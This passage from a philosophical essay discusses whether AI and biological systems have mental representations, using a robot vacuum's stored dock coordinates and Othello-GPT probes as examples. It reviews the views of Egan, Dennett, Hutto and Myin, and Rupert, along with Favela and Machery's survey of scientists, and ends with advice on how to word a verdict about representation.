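Realists could therefore disagree about the mapper. Many would say it is a fact that the coordinates are false, just as it is a fact that the dock is gone. Bielecka and Miłkowski might not, because nothing in the mapper checks the coordinates, and it stays in the empty corner until its battery runs out. By their standard, the grid has a better claim to be a representation, since the bumper can overrule the laser. They also deny that machine learning automatically produces representations, partly because many networks stay fixed after training and so no longer detect any discrepancy. Their standard is a milder form of Bickhard's demand that a system be able to detect its own errors, and it is again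 more convincing as evidence of representation than as a requirement for it.

### Egan's intentional gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan is a realist about vehicles but not about content. She divides the explanation of an ability such as seeing into two parts. The *theory proper* describes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the steps and structures it uses, and the features of its normal surroundings that its states vary with. Content belongs to an *intentional gloss*, a commentary that connects this theory to the ability we wanted to explain.

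Egan illustrates this with an imaginary visual mechanism, Visua, which computes depth. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects, so a textbook says they represent edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows, and this helps its owner to see. An editor wants one textbook for both planets, so the author says the states represent "edgedows", which include edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there wanted to know how they see edges. The author has changed what the states are said to represent to suit a wider market, although the mechanism is the same.

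A realist could reply that the author has only made the description less specific, as when we call a dog an animal. The two mechanisms also work in different surroundings, so most theories of function would assign them different contents. The frog is a better example for Egan, because the most useful content to assign depends on whether we are studying its eyes or its feeding. She thinks no further fact makes one of the candidate contents correct.

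William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists don't treat content as a commentary. The researchers who discovered that cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places then investigated what related cells represent, and that question guided their research. Egan replies that their achievement was to find out what makes the cells fire and how the firing controls behaviour. She accepts that a guess about content can guide research before anyone knows the mechanism, but she regards the guess as a placeholder.

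Egan would accept everything we observed about the mapper. The coordinates are real and steer the machine, and their correspondence to places belongs in the theory proper. Saying they represent the dock's position connects the route-planning arithmetic to the task of getting home. The route to the empty corner is a mistake only relative to that task, because the planning program computes it correctly.

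Egan's view still limits which contents we can assign. She says we could interpret a system's states as share prices only if they tracked the market. No purpose of ours would justify reading the mapper's original coordinates as a spot in the bedroom. Her view and realism differ most when two contents fit all the evidence. A realist thinks one of them may still be correct, whereas Egan asks what we are trying to explain. We can follow her advice without accepting her view, since we have to specify the behaviour to be explained anyway.

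### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way of predicting what a system will do. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. In one of his examples, a programmer says that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the program states this, but the description is useful to anyone who plays against it. Dennett considered such patterns in behaviour real, so he did not regard beliefs as fictions.

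On Dennett's view, we could say that the mapper believes the dock is by the kitchen door just from watching it drive there. We wouldn't need to find the coordinates, although changing them helps explain why the prediction works. Egan distinguishes her view from Dennett's because hers requires an inner state with its own causal role.

Bielecka and Miłkowski object that the stance has trouble with honest mistakes because it assumes that agents are rational and mostly right. According to them, Dennett admits that cognitive mistakes leave a gap in the explanation, and replies that there may be no fact about what the agent believed. They consider this indeterminacy a defect. Their objection seems too strong in Alice's case, since she remembers that the bus usually comes at 9:05, and a rational person with that memory would expect it at that time today. The objection is harder to answer when someone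 has no good reason for a mistake, for instance if they misremembered 9:50 as 9:05.

### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that tests like ours could reveal content. They argue that one thing can vary with another without being true or false, and that this remains so even when a system has the biological function of responding to the variation. They call explaining where content comes from the *hard problem of content*. Egan says a theorist can respond by abandoning content, hoping for some other natural explanation of it, or accepting it as a basic feature of the world. Hutto and Myin take the first option for what they call basic minds, but they allow that people who have learned a language can have thoughts with content.

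They could accept that the coordinates steer the mapper and that the mapper fails to get home. But they would say it fails in the way a damaged gland fails to produce a hormone. The machine has not done what it is supposed to do, but nothing inside it is false. Egan keeps content but confines it to the gloss, where it no longer needs a natural relation to produce it.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, defends a more traditional answer. He proposes that a state that tracks something is a mental representation when three conditions hold:

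1. It belongs to a system of interacting parts that explains intelligent behaviour.
2. It helps guide this behaviour partly through its ability to represent. For example, it contributes to behaviour towards the very thing that our best theory of content says it represents.
3. It has this role because of processes that are distinctive of cognition, such as changing connections in response to errors.

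Ramsey, as well as Hutto and Myin, objected that relations like covariation occur throughout nature and so can't explain what is special about representation. Rupert replies that electrical forces also occur everywhere, yet they help explain how cells copy DNA into RNA. This is a good answer to that objection, because something common can still play a special role in the right system.

Rupert also suggests how to choose between contents. Suppose a man has an inner state that correlates with his acquaintance John and makes him say "Hi, John". One day he says it to Tom, a stranger. The state could mean *John or Tom*, which fits every greeting so far, but Rupert compares this reading to a statistical model that fits its data too closely and then predicts new cases badly. This helps with the disjunction problem because we can test which content predicts better.

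Rupert's reply is less successful against the claim that nothing natural is true or false. The second condition relies on a theory that assigns contents, and Hutto and Myin deny that any such theory succeeds. Rupert thinks scientists may stipulate the relation and see whether doing so improves their models. If it does, we learn that tracking matters to behaviour, which a critic could already accept. Rupert also says he has not shown that human minds contain mental representations.

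The mapper's coordinates might meet Rupert's conditions for representation, if a vacuum cleaner driving home across a flat counts as intelligent behaviour. He mentions navigation as an example of what cognitive science explains, and storing binary code at a memory address as an example of a distinctive process.

### What researchers mean by "represents"

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test whether scientists, unlike philosophers, use the word "representation" in a settled way. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, they analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

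Each participant read four descriptions of brain recordings, in random order, and rated six statements about each on a seven-point scale. The statements described the brain activity as representing what the person saw, being about it, identifying it, carrying information about it, responding to it or processing it. In three of the studies, participants saw one of two versions of the description.

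| What the description said | Effect on answers about representing |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area responded to faces | None found |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces, with no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| The area's activity only correlated with faces, or the area also belonged to a wider network | None found |
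| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

Almost everyone answered yes when asked whether cognition involves representations. But on average, the scientists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in the first study represented faces, and they preferred to say that it responded to faces or carried information about them. Their answers clustered around the middle, so the neutral average was not the result of two opposing camps. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would be willing to call the response to the house a misrepresentation, but the scientists were unwilling to do so. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and may need reform or elimination.

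Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title, objects that scientific concepts do more than sort things into kinds. Engineers model traffic with equations for fluids, but a survey on whether traffic is a fluid would not show how useful those equations are. To judge the concept of representation, we also need to know what scientists can predict or explain with it.

Participants may also have been cautious rather than confused. One reader suggested that scientists might want to know much more about a brain area before saying it had made a mistake, and Favela and Machery, in their *Precis* of the survey, concede that their data can't rule this out. I think caution was the right response to most of the descriptions, because they reported what the activity correlated with, but nobody had changed the activity to see what happened. Caution doesn't easily explain why a role in a wider network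 made no difference to answers about representing, since most theories count such a role as relevant, though belonging to a network is still weak evidence that the network uses the information.

The survey also provides little evidence about artificial intelligence. It set computer scientists aside, and Favela and Machery acknowledge the lack of AI researchers as a limitation. Inman Harvey, commenting on the *Precis*, adds that "yes, cognition involves representations" could mean either that a theory should explain representations or that it should use them to explain other things.

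Favela and Machery now doubt that reforming or eliminating the concept of representation would succeed. They suggest that scientists might do well to tolerate an imprecise concept, because it can move between disciplines more easily. The neuroscientist Krakauer calls this a sad fate for such an important concept. We can report a result clearly without settling the word's future. If readers may understand "represents" in different ways, we should tell them what we tested.

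### Belief, understanding and moral standing

People may read too much into a positive result. For example, a state can have content without meeting the requirements for belief, as we saw with language models. Egan notes that some people think plants' internal clocks represent the time of day, but few would infer that plants have thoughts about it.

Understanding something requires more than representing it. The mapper's coordinates can represent where the dock is, but the machine can't work out that the dock will be useless during a power cut. Someone who understands docks can combine several facts about them to draw conclusions in new situations. To claim that a system understands something, we need evidence of that wider ability, not just one successful edit.

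A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. Many philosophers base moral standing on the capacity to suffer or enjoy things, while others think desires could be enough. Suppose the mapper has a state that represents damage to a wheel and makes the mapper drive more slowly. Even if that state passed every test for representation, this wouldn't show that the damage hurts. It also wouldn't show that the mapper wants to avoid damage, since a fixed rule could slow the wheels.

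### From content to consciousness

Representing something doesn't require being conscious of it, at least on the ordinary scientific view. Bob's response to the masked signal is an example, and so are the adjustments people make to their gait without noticing. But content bears on consciousness if experience is itself a kind of representation. On theories of this sort, to see a red tomato is to represent it as red in a particular way, and what the experience is like depends on how it represents the tomato.

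These theories count only some representations as experiences. In 1995 Dretske added two main requirements. The state's function must come from evolution, and the state must supply information the creature can use to form beliefs and learn. Michael Tye proposed that an experience's content is ready to affect beliefs and desires, and that a creature can have the experience without having concepts for everything the experience represents. Higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, require the creature to represent itself as being in the state.

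The additions matter because our tests don't cover them. The mapper fails Dretske's first requirement because engineers gave its coordinates their function. A network's training is more like learning than evolution, and Dretske used functions acquired by learning to explain thought rather than experience. Even if a state met all his requirements, that would settle the matter only if his theory were right. Critics argue that two people might represent the same colours but experience them differently.

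Some philosophers explain content in terms of consciousness, rather than the other way around. Terence Horgan and George Graham propose that conscious states have definite contents because of what it is like to be in them, and that these contents help fix those of unconscious states, which must make rational sense together with the conscious ones. If consciousness is the source of all definite content, a positive result for a system with no experience must be misleading.

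Egan replies that scientists don't work this way. Charles Gallistel uses where desert ants run and when they go wrong as evidence that they represent their position, without asking whether they feel anything. So we can investigate content without first detecting consciousness. Content might still depend on consciousness, though, and someone who accepts Horgan and Graham's view should add that assumption to the verdict.

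### How to word a verdict

A verdict should specify the state, its content, the behaviour the content helps explain, the tests the state passed, and the theory of function that sets the standard of correctness.

| | Mapper | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| State | The stored pair of coordinates | Activations along the directions that linear probes found |
| Content | The dock is by the kitchen door | Which discs belong to the player about to move |
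| Behaviour | The route it takes when its battery is low | Which moves it predicts |
| Tests passed | It drove to the old position after someone moved the dock, and to the bathroom after an engineer changed the coordinates | Probes read the discs' owners accurately, and changing an owner changed the predicted moves to fit |
| Theory of function | Design, because engineers built the machine to get home | Training, because the state helped reduce errors in predicting moves |

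We should also report tests that nobody has run or that gave unclear results. When researchers edited the board represented in Othello-GPT, the list of moves stayed in the input. The edits show that the represented board can override the effect of those moves on the network's predictions, but not that it can guide the predictions once the list is gone. We should also mention that the researchers induced the errors.

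A verdict applies only to the behaviour it specifies. For instance, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude supports a verdict about how it answers questions on a passage, but not about how it continues the passage.

Naming the theory of function matters most when theories conflict. For the frog, we could write, "This state represents food, if the needs of the mechanism that controls the tongue determine the state's content." Neander would reject the condition but could accept the evidence about what triggers the state and what the frog does next. Egan could accept the sentence as a gloss on the frog's feeding. If we wrote only that the frog knows where its food is, neither could tell which part of the claim to dispute.
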